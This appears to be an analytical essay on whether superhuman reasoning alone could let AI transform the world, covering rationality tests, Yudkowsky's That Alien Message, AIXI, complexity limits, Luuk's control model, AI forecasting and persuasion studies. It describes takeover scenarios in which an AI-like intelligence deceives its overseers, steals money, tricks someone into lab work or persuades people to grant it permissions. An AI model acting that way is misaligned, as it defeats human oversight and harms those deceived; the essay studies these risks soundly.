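A capable model can still be inconsistent, at least in some areas. The clearest evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025. o1 solved every reflection puzzle and every card-selection problem but scored 0 on the illusion of control, though on very few questions. Models that reason at length contradicted themselves in linked forecasts. Claude Sonnet 4 was strong at programming for its time, but when Hägele and colleagues asked it about being disconnected, its response differed in nearly every sample.

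The gap remains unproven for the strongest systems of 2026. None of these studies reports axiom tests for a system that works at the frontier of mathematics, and Qian and He include recent models but measure accuracy. Evidence from weaker models suggests that longer reasoning makes choices more consistent, so the gap may have narrowed. It may also have moved to harder decisions, which nobody has tested. A system producing headline results in mathematics may also work for hours, check its own steps and discard failed attempts, while a typical rationality test requires one quick reply. A fair comparison would give the same system the same time and tools for both.

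### Recht's objection

In *The Rationality of the Language Machines*, Recht argues that the problem is more basic than test scores, because mathematical rationality requires language without ambiguity and natural language is always ambiguous and always changing. By mathematical rationality he means expressing a decision in measurable outcomes and probabilities and then computing the best option. Most people who consult a chatbot about their business or life don't ask it to write an optimisation program. They get a pleasant reply, sometimes with charts, which Recht considers closer to a magic eight ball than to a linear program (a standard method for finding the best plan within fixed limits). He adds that the models still make mistakes that aren't even logical, and that programmers have to coax coding agents with kind, encouraging prompts.

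Andrews observes that a model may answer differently when the same choice is put in different words or even in a different order. He would count such differences as failures of consistency, much as psychologists do with people.

But Recht also grants that coding agents can optimise all sorts of things, and that it is easy to get a language model to write a program that makes rational choices by Bayesian methods. A model whose own replies are inconsistent can therefore hand a well-defined decision to such a program, just as a person who is bad at long division can use a calculator. Recht remarks that most people don't use chatbots this way, but that describes present habits, and an AI system acting on its own could write such a program whenever it helped.

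However, the program solves only the problem it is given. Suppose a bakery asks an AI agent how many loaves to bake each day. A loaf costs $1 to make and sells for $3, and unsold loaves are worthless. The most profitable number, on average, is the one that demand will exceed on one day in three. If the agent assumes that demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 400 loaves, its program will return 300. If it assumes between 100 and 250, the program will return 200. Both answers are optimal given their assumptions, but the calculation can't show which assumption is right, or whether the bakery should be selling a different product.

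The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility theory to cases where the probabilities aren't given, thought the theory applied only to "small worlds", where one can list the possible outcomes in advance. A language model with a computer can be as rational as anyone could want in a small world, but outside small worlds it also needs judgement, which the consistency tests don't measure.

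## Whether reasoning alone could transform the world

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the most vivid version of the claim that superhuman rationality is enough for transformative AI.

In the story, stars begin to change in brightness, timed so that the changes are seen from Earth one second apart. Humanity, whose average IQ in this world is 140, reads the changes as binary digits. Over about seven weeks, 4,194,304 digits arrive and form a kind of picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, which scientists spend thinking. By the fifth picture, they understand the physics of the place shown, which has five spatial dimensions, well enough to predict almost exactly what they will see. Much later, the humans turn out to be living in a simulation run by rather unintelligent creatures who think far more slowly than they do. They study the creatures' psychology, persuade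 them to grant access to their internet, read their physics papers and trick one of them into mixing vials of proteins, which assemble into microscopic machines. All this takes three days for the creatures and half a billion years for the humans.

The humans stand for an AI system and the creatures for us. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near making efficient use of his evidence. He adds that a superintelligent Bayesian reasoner (one that updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule) with a webcam would have general relativity under consideration by the third frame of a falling apple. As an argument that reasoning is sufficient, this needs three premises:

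1. The evidence people already have determines the knowledge needed to transform the world.
2. A good enough reasoner could extract that knowledge with a feasible amount of computing.
3. Whoever had the knowledge could act on it quickly.

The story combines good reasoning with a speed-up of about 60 billion times, which fits half a billion years of thinking into three days. It therefore can't show what better reasoning would achieve without the extra time.

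### What the evidence can settle

Evidence can be measured in bits. To compare two theories A and B, take the probability that each gives to an observation:

evidence for A over B, in bits = log₂ [P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)]

If an observation has a probability of 0.8 under hypothesis A and 0.1 under hypothesis B, the ratio is 8 and the observation provides three bits of evidence for A. One bit can halve the number of equally likely hypotheses, so 30 well-chosen bits can identify one among a billion. A reasoner who eliminated only a quarter of the remaining hypotheses with each observation would need about 72 observations. A frame from a basic 640-by-480 webcam, at 24 bits per pixel, contains over seven million bits. Yudkowsky is right that the existence of a theoretical limit doesn't mean people are near it.

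However, if two theories give a picture the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the picture provides zero bits of evidence for one over the other, no matter how many pixels it has. titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, compares this with a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on. Successive frames of a video also repeat one another, so once 2,000 frames have shown an apple falling at constant acceleration, the next one adds almost nothing.

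titotal then works through what a video of falling apples could reveal. Under Newton's law, any two masses attract each other. For two apples of 0.1 kilograms half a metre apart, the force is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. The video therefore shows two apples falling side by side and not approaching each other, which looks like evidence against mutual attraction. To explain the fall by Newton's law, the reasoner must assume an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. Several other theories fit the frames at least as well:

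- the camera is on a spaceship that is accelerating steadily;
- the ground exerts a constant force on everything above it;
- objects have some hidden property, like electric charge, that draws them to the ground;
- objects accelerate by nature unless something stops them.

Even a reasoner who guessed that masses attract would have to find out how the force changes with distance, and the webcam can't measure that precisely enough. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. General relativity is harder still to detect. Its prediction for Mercury's orbit differs from Newton's by about 43 arcseconds a century, roughly a hundredth of a degree. titotal illustrates the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer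 graphics made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity.

titotal is attacking a stronger claim than Yudkowsky made, and acknowledges that the passage has other readings. Yudkowsky wrote only that general relativity would be among the hypotheses under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's. A mind with enough mathematics might well write down Einstein's equations along with millions of others, since Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry some sixty years before Einstein used it. But this weaker reading doesn't support the first premise. An engineer can't build anything from a list of millions of theories without knowing which one is right.

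As titotal also says, a real AI system wouldn't have to work from three frames. It could look up general relativity on the internet, so the premise should be about everything people have recorded. Those records sometimes contain an answer nobody has seen. Astronomers had measured the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before Einstein explained it. Hendrik Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives an opposite example, Archimedes, whose ability was probably comparable to Einstein's. He had no precise records of planetary motion and no experiments on the speed of light, so he had no reason to prefer relativity to any other theory he might have imagined.

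Today's records hold enough evidence to answer some questions by reasoning, as Einstein's did, but for others we are like Archimedes and need new observations. If a new drug damages the liver of one patient in ten thousand, a superb reasoner might suspect it from the molecule's structure and the history of similar drugs. But if the records fit two mechanisms, and only one of them causes the damage, somebody has to test the drug.

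### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

When several theories fit the evidence equally well, a reasoner has to choose between them by how plausible each was beforehand. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a general way to set these starting probabilities, now called Solomonoff induction.

1. Treat every program that a general-purpose computer can run as a hypothesis about what produces the observations.
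2. Give a program that is ℓ bits long a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output conflicts with the observations so far.
4. Predict the next observation by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that predict each possibility.

Suppose only two programs survive, one 10 bits long that predicts a 0 and one 15 bits long that predicts a 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If some program produces the observations, the method's total error over an endless series of predictions stays below a limit that depends on the length of the shortest such program. No other general method of prediction is a better candidate for the ideal. But the webcam example still fails, because a short program in which things simply accelerate downwards would outweigh a longer one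 that includes general relativity.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Some programs run for ever without printing their next digit, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer can approximate the answer by running more programs for longer, but it can't tell how close it has come. Considering only short programs makes their number finite, but still far too large to run them all. About 2 × 10⁹⁰ programs are 300 bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

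The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action. His theoretical agent, AIXI, receives a reward from its environment at each step and tries to collect as much as it can. Let q be a program that could be producing the agent's observations, ℓ(q) its length, and R(q, π) the total reward that the agent would collect by following plan π if q were the true environment. AIXI scores each plan by

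V(π) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) R(q, π), added up over all programs q that fit the past

AIXI takes the first action of the plan with the highest score, observes what happens and calculates again. It maximises expected utility, using Solomonoff's weights as the probabilities. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason those weights are, and it must also compare every possible plan. No machine can run it, unlike Russell and Subramanian's bounded-optimal program, which is the best program a given machine can run.

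AIXI is still useful for asking whether intelligence has an upper limit. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) measures intelligence on a scale from 0 to 1, as an agent's expected performance averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, so intelligence in this sense is bounded.

If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, the limit would be easy to reach. Many schoolchildren already play perfectly, and a faster computer couldn't play any better. In chess, where a search to the end of the game takes too long, programs can only get closer to the limit. Hutter doubts that people are near the limit for the world as a whole, but says he can't rule it out. He also points out that a tiny numerical advantage near the limit might decide who wins a competition. We can therefore infer little from a limit on intelligence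 about how much a machine could change the world before reaching it.

Hutter also distinguishes thinking time from information. If an agent speeds up while its surroundings don't, it can think longer about each observation but receives fewer observations for each hour of its own thinking, so its decisions become better reasoned but less well informed. The humans in *That Alien Message* are an extreme case, since they have ten years to study each picture and can't ask for a different one.

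### Hard problems and approximate answers

AIXI needs impossible amounts of computing because it is perfect, but the second premise requires only a reasoner good enough to find what matters. The main argument against that premise comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to choose from, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion. Some methods avoid checking every route, but all known methods that guarantee the shortest one can take exponentially longer as the number of cities grows. If each extra city doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more cities in the same time.

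The writer Ramez Naam has used this kind of argument against a sudden leap to superintelligence. The essayist Gwern reconstructs its steps in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Most problems that an intelligent agent has to solve are hard in this sense, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals do. Its rewards are also only slightly larger, which makes little difference in the long run. AI systems would therefore have little effect on the world.

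Gwern considers each of these steps doubtful or false. The theory concerns methods that always find the exact answer, even in the worst case, and people rarely need that. Researchers have solved a traveling salesman problem with 85,900 cities exactly. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Engineers can also sometimes replace a hard problem with an easier one. For example, a warehouse robot doesn't need human-like vision if the floor has barcodes.

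Gwern also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. Judging by their ratings, the chess program Komodo in 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If no games were drawn, it would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Neither player comes close to solving chess, yet Komodo would almost always win a match.

Chess is a favourable example, however, because a player only has to be better than the opponent. A new material has to work, and a slightly better approximation may still be too inaccurate to predict whether it will. The computation can also become unmanageable without growing exponentially. One standard method for accurate calculations in chemistry takes time proportional to the seventh power of the molecule's size, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128.

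Protein folding, one of Naam's own examples, shows that a problem can have a shortcut even when calculating the answer directly is hopeless. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. It had learned from some 170,000 structures that biologists had measured over several decades, so it didn't need to simulate the physics of each fold.

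Some processes may have no such shortcut. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram describes systems that nobody can predict faster than by working through their behaviour step by step. He calls this property computational irreducibility, and it would limit any AI system as much as it limits people. But in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, he adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of simpler behaviour, which brains and sciences exploit. He doesn't claim that these pockets include whatever an engineer needs. The complexity argument therefore doesn't establish a general barrier, but the second premise has to be checked for each problem.

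### Data and hardware

AlphaFold's reliance on decades of measurements illustrates a more specific argument by Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. Benthall asks how far a system could improve its own predictions by rewriting itself. He starts from Bayes' rule, in which H is a hypothesis and D the data:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

A system can improve its predictions in four ways. It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could also start with a better prior, P(H), but Benthall argues that it has no intelligent way to choose one, because the prior is by definition what the system believes before it learns from data. Finally, it can get better data, which requires interacting with the world. He concludes that a system can improve only so much by rewriting its own algorithms before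 it needs more hardware and more data.

This conclusion assumes that a system can't improve itself without predicting better, which is plausible for most kinds of improvement. It also assumes that the prior is fixed. In practice, the assumptions built into a program are often its designers' guesses, and a system could test alternatives on data it already has. A strict Bayesian would count this as learning from data, but it would still improve the system without new measurements. For growth to level off, Benthall's argument also requires the cost of data and hardware to rise as the system improves, which is a question for models of diminishing returns in AI research. Benthall calls his argument less than decisive.

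The argument also doesn't establish how close present systems are to their limits. If a program could learn a hundred times as much from its existing data, it could improve a great deal before it needed more data. Benthall's limits count against an explosion driven by self-modification alone, but they don't stop a system from buying computers and running experiments.

### From knowledge to results

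Yudkowsky has since accepted that experiments slow progress. He and Nate Soares compare research to a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the companion website to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone spends two hours riding a horse to and from a shop and one hour choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only two and a half times as fast. Even instant travel would leave the hour in the shop. Similarly, a civilisation that thought a thousand times as fast as ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast.

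They also argue that better thinking can shorten the hour in the shop. A good reasoner may notice that old observations already answer the question, or find a quicker test that is just as reliable. It can run many cheap tests at once and untangle the results afterwards. It can also skip the test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Their example is the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, because better methods and equipment let them map most of the genome in the last two years.

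All of these save time, and scientists already use them. But the genome project still took thirteen years, part of which went into developing the equipment that made the end so fast. Some processes also take a set amount of time. Researchers testing whether a treatment prevents dementia over ten years can measure a blood marker after six months instead, but only if they have good evidence that the marker predicts dementia. Gathering that evidence may itself take years, unless old medical records already contain it.

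Getting materials and permission also takes time. A brilliant chip design is useless until someone builds a factory that can make the chip, and the factory needs specialised machines, electricity and planning approval. Regulators, courts and owners can refuse permission however good the reasoning is. In *That Alien Message*, the humans get around these obstacles by reading the results of the creatures' own experiments, stealing money and deceiving somebody with access to laboratory equipment. Their victory therefore depends on others to collect data and do physical work.

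Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, turns these limits into a simple model. He gives an agent scores from 0 to 1 for intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C). Intelligence here means skill at picking hypotheses that will pass a test, for a given amount of knowledge and computing power. Control means the actions that the agent is able and permitted to take. Its impact is then

impact = IKC + KC + C

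The first term is the effect of making new discoveries and using them, the middle term is the effect of following known procedures, and the last is the effect of control by itself, as when a ruler of ordinary ability gives orders to an army. For an agent with control of 0.1 and knowledge of 0.5, raising intelligence from 0.5 to the maximum of 1 increases impact from 0.175 to 0.2, or by about 14%. By contrast, doubling the agent's control doubles its impact, and an agent with no control has no impact.

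These results follow from the formula Luuk chose. It equals C × (1 + K + IK), so raising intelligence from 0 to 1 can never increase impact by more than half. He describes the formula as a way to keep the separate routes in view, not as a measured law. It also leaves out how an intelligent agent might gain knowledge and control over time. He therefore adds that a rapid catastrophe would require the agent to have enough knowledge at the start or acquire it quickly, turn it into control quickly, and then misuse that control.

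To study how quickly an agent could acquire knowledge, Luuk simulates one that tests hypotheses one after another. Some hypotheses become testable only after the agent has confirmed others, and in most scenarios many are worthless. With probability β, which stands for intelligence, the agent picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are productive, its chance of choosing a productive one is

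π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

An ordinary agent has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one 0.9. When 5% of hypotheses are productive, their chances are 14.5% and 90.5%, so the superintelligent agent finds the next productive hypothesis about six times as fast. The advantage approaches nine as productive hypotheses become rarer, and disappears when every hypothesis is productive. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two of the scenarios, ten of the hypotheses also need authorisation, which makes testing them 20 times as slow in the digital case and five times as slow in the physical one. These are the average times the agents needed to make all the gains they could:

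| Scenario | Ordinary agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no worthless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three worthless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital tests, little initial knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with authorisation delays | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical tests, little initial knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
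| The same, with authorisation delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The superintelligent agent with physical tests took nearly eleven times as long as the ordinary agent with digital ones. Authorisation delays also slowed the superintelligent agent proportionally more. With digital tests, they made it take 4.9 times as long and the ordinary agent 1.6 times as long, because the superintelligent agent had wasted so little time before the delays were added.

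The simulation illustrates Luuk's argument but isn't independent evidence for it. The maximum speed-up of nine is 0.9 divided by 0.1, and nobody knows whether human scientists pick the best available hypothesis a tenth of the time. When Luuk compares the superintelligent agent with one whose β is 0.009, the maximum rises to 100, and the speed-up with physical tests rises to 55. He acknowledges that the simulation also holds the length of each test fixed, which rules out the faster experiments that Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

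Moreover, if laboratory science as a whole went nine times as fast, it would do ninety years of work in ten, which could well amount to a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Luuk argues against a takeover within days or weeks, and fixed testing times do make that less likely if it requires new physical technology, but they aren't evidence against a transformation over a decade or two.

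He accepts that events could move much faster where every step is digital. An AI system can test a program or a mathematical proof without waiting for a laboratory, and it can distribute new software to existing machines almost immediately. The need for permission may still delay it, but a clever system might persuade people to grant it. Luuk replies that persuading one person achieves little where several people must approve a decision independently, though only some institutions require this. Owners may also willingly give a system more control because its decisions make money.

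The third premise therefore needs estimates for particular technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes defining a technology precisely, such as a space probe that can copy itself from local materials, and stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control. The next step is to estimate how long they would need to develop it. The same AI workers might need days for a piece of software and many years for the probe.

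## What better judgement is worth in practice

Laboratory tests and factory construction can delay a new technology however good the reasoning behind it. Business strategy and public policy involve fewer physical delays, but Ozzie Gooen (2025), who builds software for analysing decisions, argues in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that AI systems with better judgement would gain influence gradually there too. He has in mind systems that could answer questions such as which public companies should dismiss their chief executives, or which forms of government do most for economic growth. He expects gradual influence even though he thinks developers could build such systems with existing technology and finds it plausible that they could be twice as effective as the best human intellectuals.

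### Why good advice often changes little

One of Gooen's reasons is that few people act on accurate analysis. The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that experts' predictions are often unreliable and that better forecasting methods exist, but few organisations use them. Gooen expects that if these methods became 50% more accurate, many people would take a while to notice. He says the commentators with the largest audiences are arguably much better at marketing than at research.

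He also thinks conventional wisdom is often decent, which leaves few opportunities for much better decisions. When a major decision goes wrong, the cause is often a conflict of interest or ideological stubbornness, and often somebody had already recommended the right course. If a minister keeps a loss-making factory open because it is in her constituency, a better forecast of its losses won't change her decision.

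Finally, strategy is only a small part of what makes an organisation succeed. Some companies do well because they have a monopoly, others because they get a long list of details right. Gooen guesses that improving a company's overall strategy by 20% might increase its profits by only 0.5%. He offers no data for this figure and describes the post as a collection of thoughts that should be followed by harder evidence.

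In the discussion that followed, he also guessed that a company developing language models might become about 5% more effective each year if it had a 10% better strategist. Relative to the improvement in strategy, this effect is 20 times as large as the one in his first guess, and over ten years it would compound to about 63%. Both guesses could be right, since strategy may matter more in an AI laboratory than in a supermarket chain, but then neither is much use as a general estimate of what judgement is worth.

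### A worked example

Suppose half of the projects proposed to an organisation are good. A good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 1. An adviser assesses each proposal correctly with probability p, and the organisation carries out the ones the adviser approves. The average result per proposal is

value = ½ × p − ½ × (1 − p) = p − ½

An adviser who tosses a coin yields 0 per proposal on average. One who is right 70% of the time yields 0.2, one who is right 80% of the time yields 0.3, and one who is always right yields 0.5.

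Going from 70% to 80% therefore raises the value of these choices by 50%. But if they determine only 5% of the organisation's output, and the other 95% stays the same, total output rises by 2.5%. Replacing the 70% adviser with a perfect one would add 7.5%, the most that better judgement could add. Gooen's guess about profits fits the same arithmetic if strategy determines 2.5% of profits.

The result depends on how good decisions are at the start. If the current adviser is right only 55% of the time, a ten-point improvement triples the value of the choices, from 0.05 to 0.15, and adds 10% to total output. Gooen's conclusion therefore depends heavily on his claim that conventional wisdom is usually decent. Profits can also change by a larger percentage than output. A company that takes in $100 and spends $90 makes $10. If better choices bring in 2.5% more at no extra cost, it makes $12.50,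 a rise of 25%.

### When one decision governs everything

Now suppose a general has to choose between two plans, one of which will win the war and the other lose it. An adviser who is right 80% of the time instead of 70% helps the general win ten more wars in every hundred. If a victory counts as 1 and a defeat as −1, the average result rises from 0.4 to 0.6. That is again a 50% increase, but it applies to everything the army is trying to achieve instead of 5% of it. A laboratory that stakes its whole budget on one research direction is in a similar position.

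The advantage grows if success requires several correct decisions in a row. If it requires five, the 70% adviser succeeds about 17% of the time and the 80% adviser about 33%. So a modest improvement in judgement can be worth a great deal to an organisation that must get every decision in a series right, though it can be worth little to one whose many small choices average out.

Few real cases are this extreme. A laboratory can divide its budget between two directions, and a general with three times as many troops may win with either plan. It is also hard to tell which adviser is better when the decisions are large and one-off. Over 20 decisions, the 80% adviser gets 16 right on average and the 70% adviser 14, but the worse adviser will do at least as well by luck about three times in ten. A reader of Gooen's post raised this problem and doubted that people would gain enough confidence in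 an AI strategist to use it. Gooen replied that people should arguably be just as suspicious of most human strategists, and that prediction markets (where people bet on future events) would be a good test of both.

### Agents that act on their own judgement

Gooen assumes that an AI system gives advice and people decide whether to follow it. Another reader worried that strategic ability might be the last ability an AI system needed to take over the world, and would prefer more passive systems that don't plan anything but could still replace academia as the main judge of what is true.

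*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, by benwr, develops a similar concern. It defines a strategically superhuman agent as one that is "better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action". Like leading chief executives, generals and politicians, such an agent would predict how people behave, persuade them, build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years. It wouldn't need to be good at everything, because it could pay people to do what it couldn't, such as solving a Rubik's Cube. benwr claims that AI agents won't threaten humanity's survival until they match people at strategic action, and probably will soon afterwards.

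Gooen commented that a brilliant strategist running on a laptop with little money wouldn't achieve much, and that people would have other AI tools to compete with it. benwr answered that the definition concerns action, not reasoning, so the program on the laptop doesn't qualify until it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups. This reply makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, because an agent that already outperforms the best human groups in the real world is dangerous almost by definition. How a good reasoner would acquire the resources remains unclear. Gooen granted that a system with better strategy than people and $10 billion could do "a fair bit of damage".

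Another commenter pointed out that the human groups will also improve as they adopt AI tools, so the standard keeps rising. benwr accepts this but expects AI agents to be able to copy many of the improvements.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Two of the skills on benwr's list, forecasting and persuasion, are fairly easy to measure. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, quotes these predictions.

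Narayanan and Kapoor's reason is that some tasks have a high "irreducible error". If everything anyone could know about an election gives one candidate a 70% chance, the best possible forecaster will say 70%, and the other candidate will still win three in ten such elections. They think trained people are already close to the best possible accuracy in many areas. They contrast these with chess, where machines win because human thinking is too slow. The objection in the critical reply is that we can't tell from our own level of understanding how random the world is. People once seemed stuck at predicting protein structures too, until AlphaFold did far better.

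Narayanan and Kapoor's later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. This claim is close to Gooen's view, and it could be true even if the prediction about human performance is false.

### Forecasting results

Until recently, the best human forecasters were clearly ahead of AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarises four quarterly contests, from mid-2024 to mid-2025, in which the forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of its top human forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same questions. The humans led every time, although in one quarter their lead could have been due to chance. In May 2026, Metaculus's professionals still ranked above every individual bot on its leaderboard.

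On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A year earlier, a bot using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come 37th of 551. The 2026 questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasts earned more points the closer they were to the outcome and the longer they stayed close. Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four startups with more than $15 million in funding between them.

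This was one tournament, and the people who enter it aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Its questions covered only about four months, while many institutions need forecasts for years ahead.

ForecastBench, a continuously updated test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. The result is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it.

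The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it relies on statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that using these predictions makes the comparison unfair, because the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, which research has found makes their forecasts more accurate. Good Judgment provides forecasts to clients and so has an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. It is also directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was mainly about teams.

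Good Judgment's other complaint is that AI systems may simply copy prediction markets. On one set of questions, GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been given. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026 and found that none reliably beat the market price supplied with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

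These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people have nearly reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. They also fit the possibility that AI systems are on their way past the human level, which the past year's improvement makes a serious one. So far, AI has roughly caught up with strong individual forecasters, but nobody has shown that it meaningfully outperforms teams of them.

Some developers cite trading profits as evidence that AI already forecasts better than people. One of the founders of the startup Preseen used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats results like this as a sign that AI superforecasters have arrived. But millions of people use prediction markets, so a few such records could come from luck. A gambler who starts with $35 and stakes everything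 on sixteen fair double-or-nothing bets in a row has a 1 in 65,536 chance of ending up with about $2.3 million. A published list of all the founder's bets, with the market price at the time of each, would be better evidence.

Cheap forecasts may matter more than accurate ones. According to the Hindustan Times, human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A company with $2,000 at stake would never pay $10,000 for a forecast, but it might well pay a few dollars. In the adviser example, cheap forecasts would raise the share of output that depends on careful choices above 5%, even if the adviser were no more accurate than before.

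*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, also traces AI's advantage to speed. AI's judgement is still generally worse than people's, he writes, but in half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. It can therefore use historical records to work out what a person would have to estimate by feel. He thinks using the forecasts may be the harder problem, because a decision-maker needs to know what would make an outcome more or less likely, as well as how likely it is.

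A government considering a vaccine mandate, for instance, needs forecasts of mortality with and without one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts it cites believe that AI has since improved but is still worse than the best superforecasters. A win in the Metaculus Cup may therefore overstate how much the same system would help with a decision.

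Gooen's claim that few people act on accurate analysis has held up only in part. A founder of the startup Preseen says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, because they can move fast when they expect to make money. Another startup, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for future regulation and has worked for the British government. Organisations that profit directly from accuracy are adopting the forecasts first. If they take business from competitors that ignore good analysis, its use could spread faster than Gooen expects.

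### Persuasion results

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics, and the researchers measured each persuader's effect as how much more agreement changed than in this group.

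The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, "selected" workers who had won their places in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers who were professional fundraisers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The best performers could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
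|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI system that beat them, and could see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. They did better than they had before coaching, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI led them by 4.1 points in a comparison within the same experiment. The same kind of comparison puts its lead over the uncoached debaters at 6.0 points, rather than 4.6.

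The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The AI therefore achieved its superhuman result mainly by delivering more information in the time available, and there is little sign that its judgement about which arguments to use was better than a champion debater's.

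In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more, and those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave about 21 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

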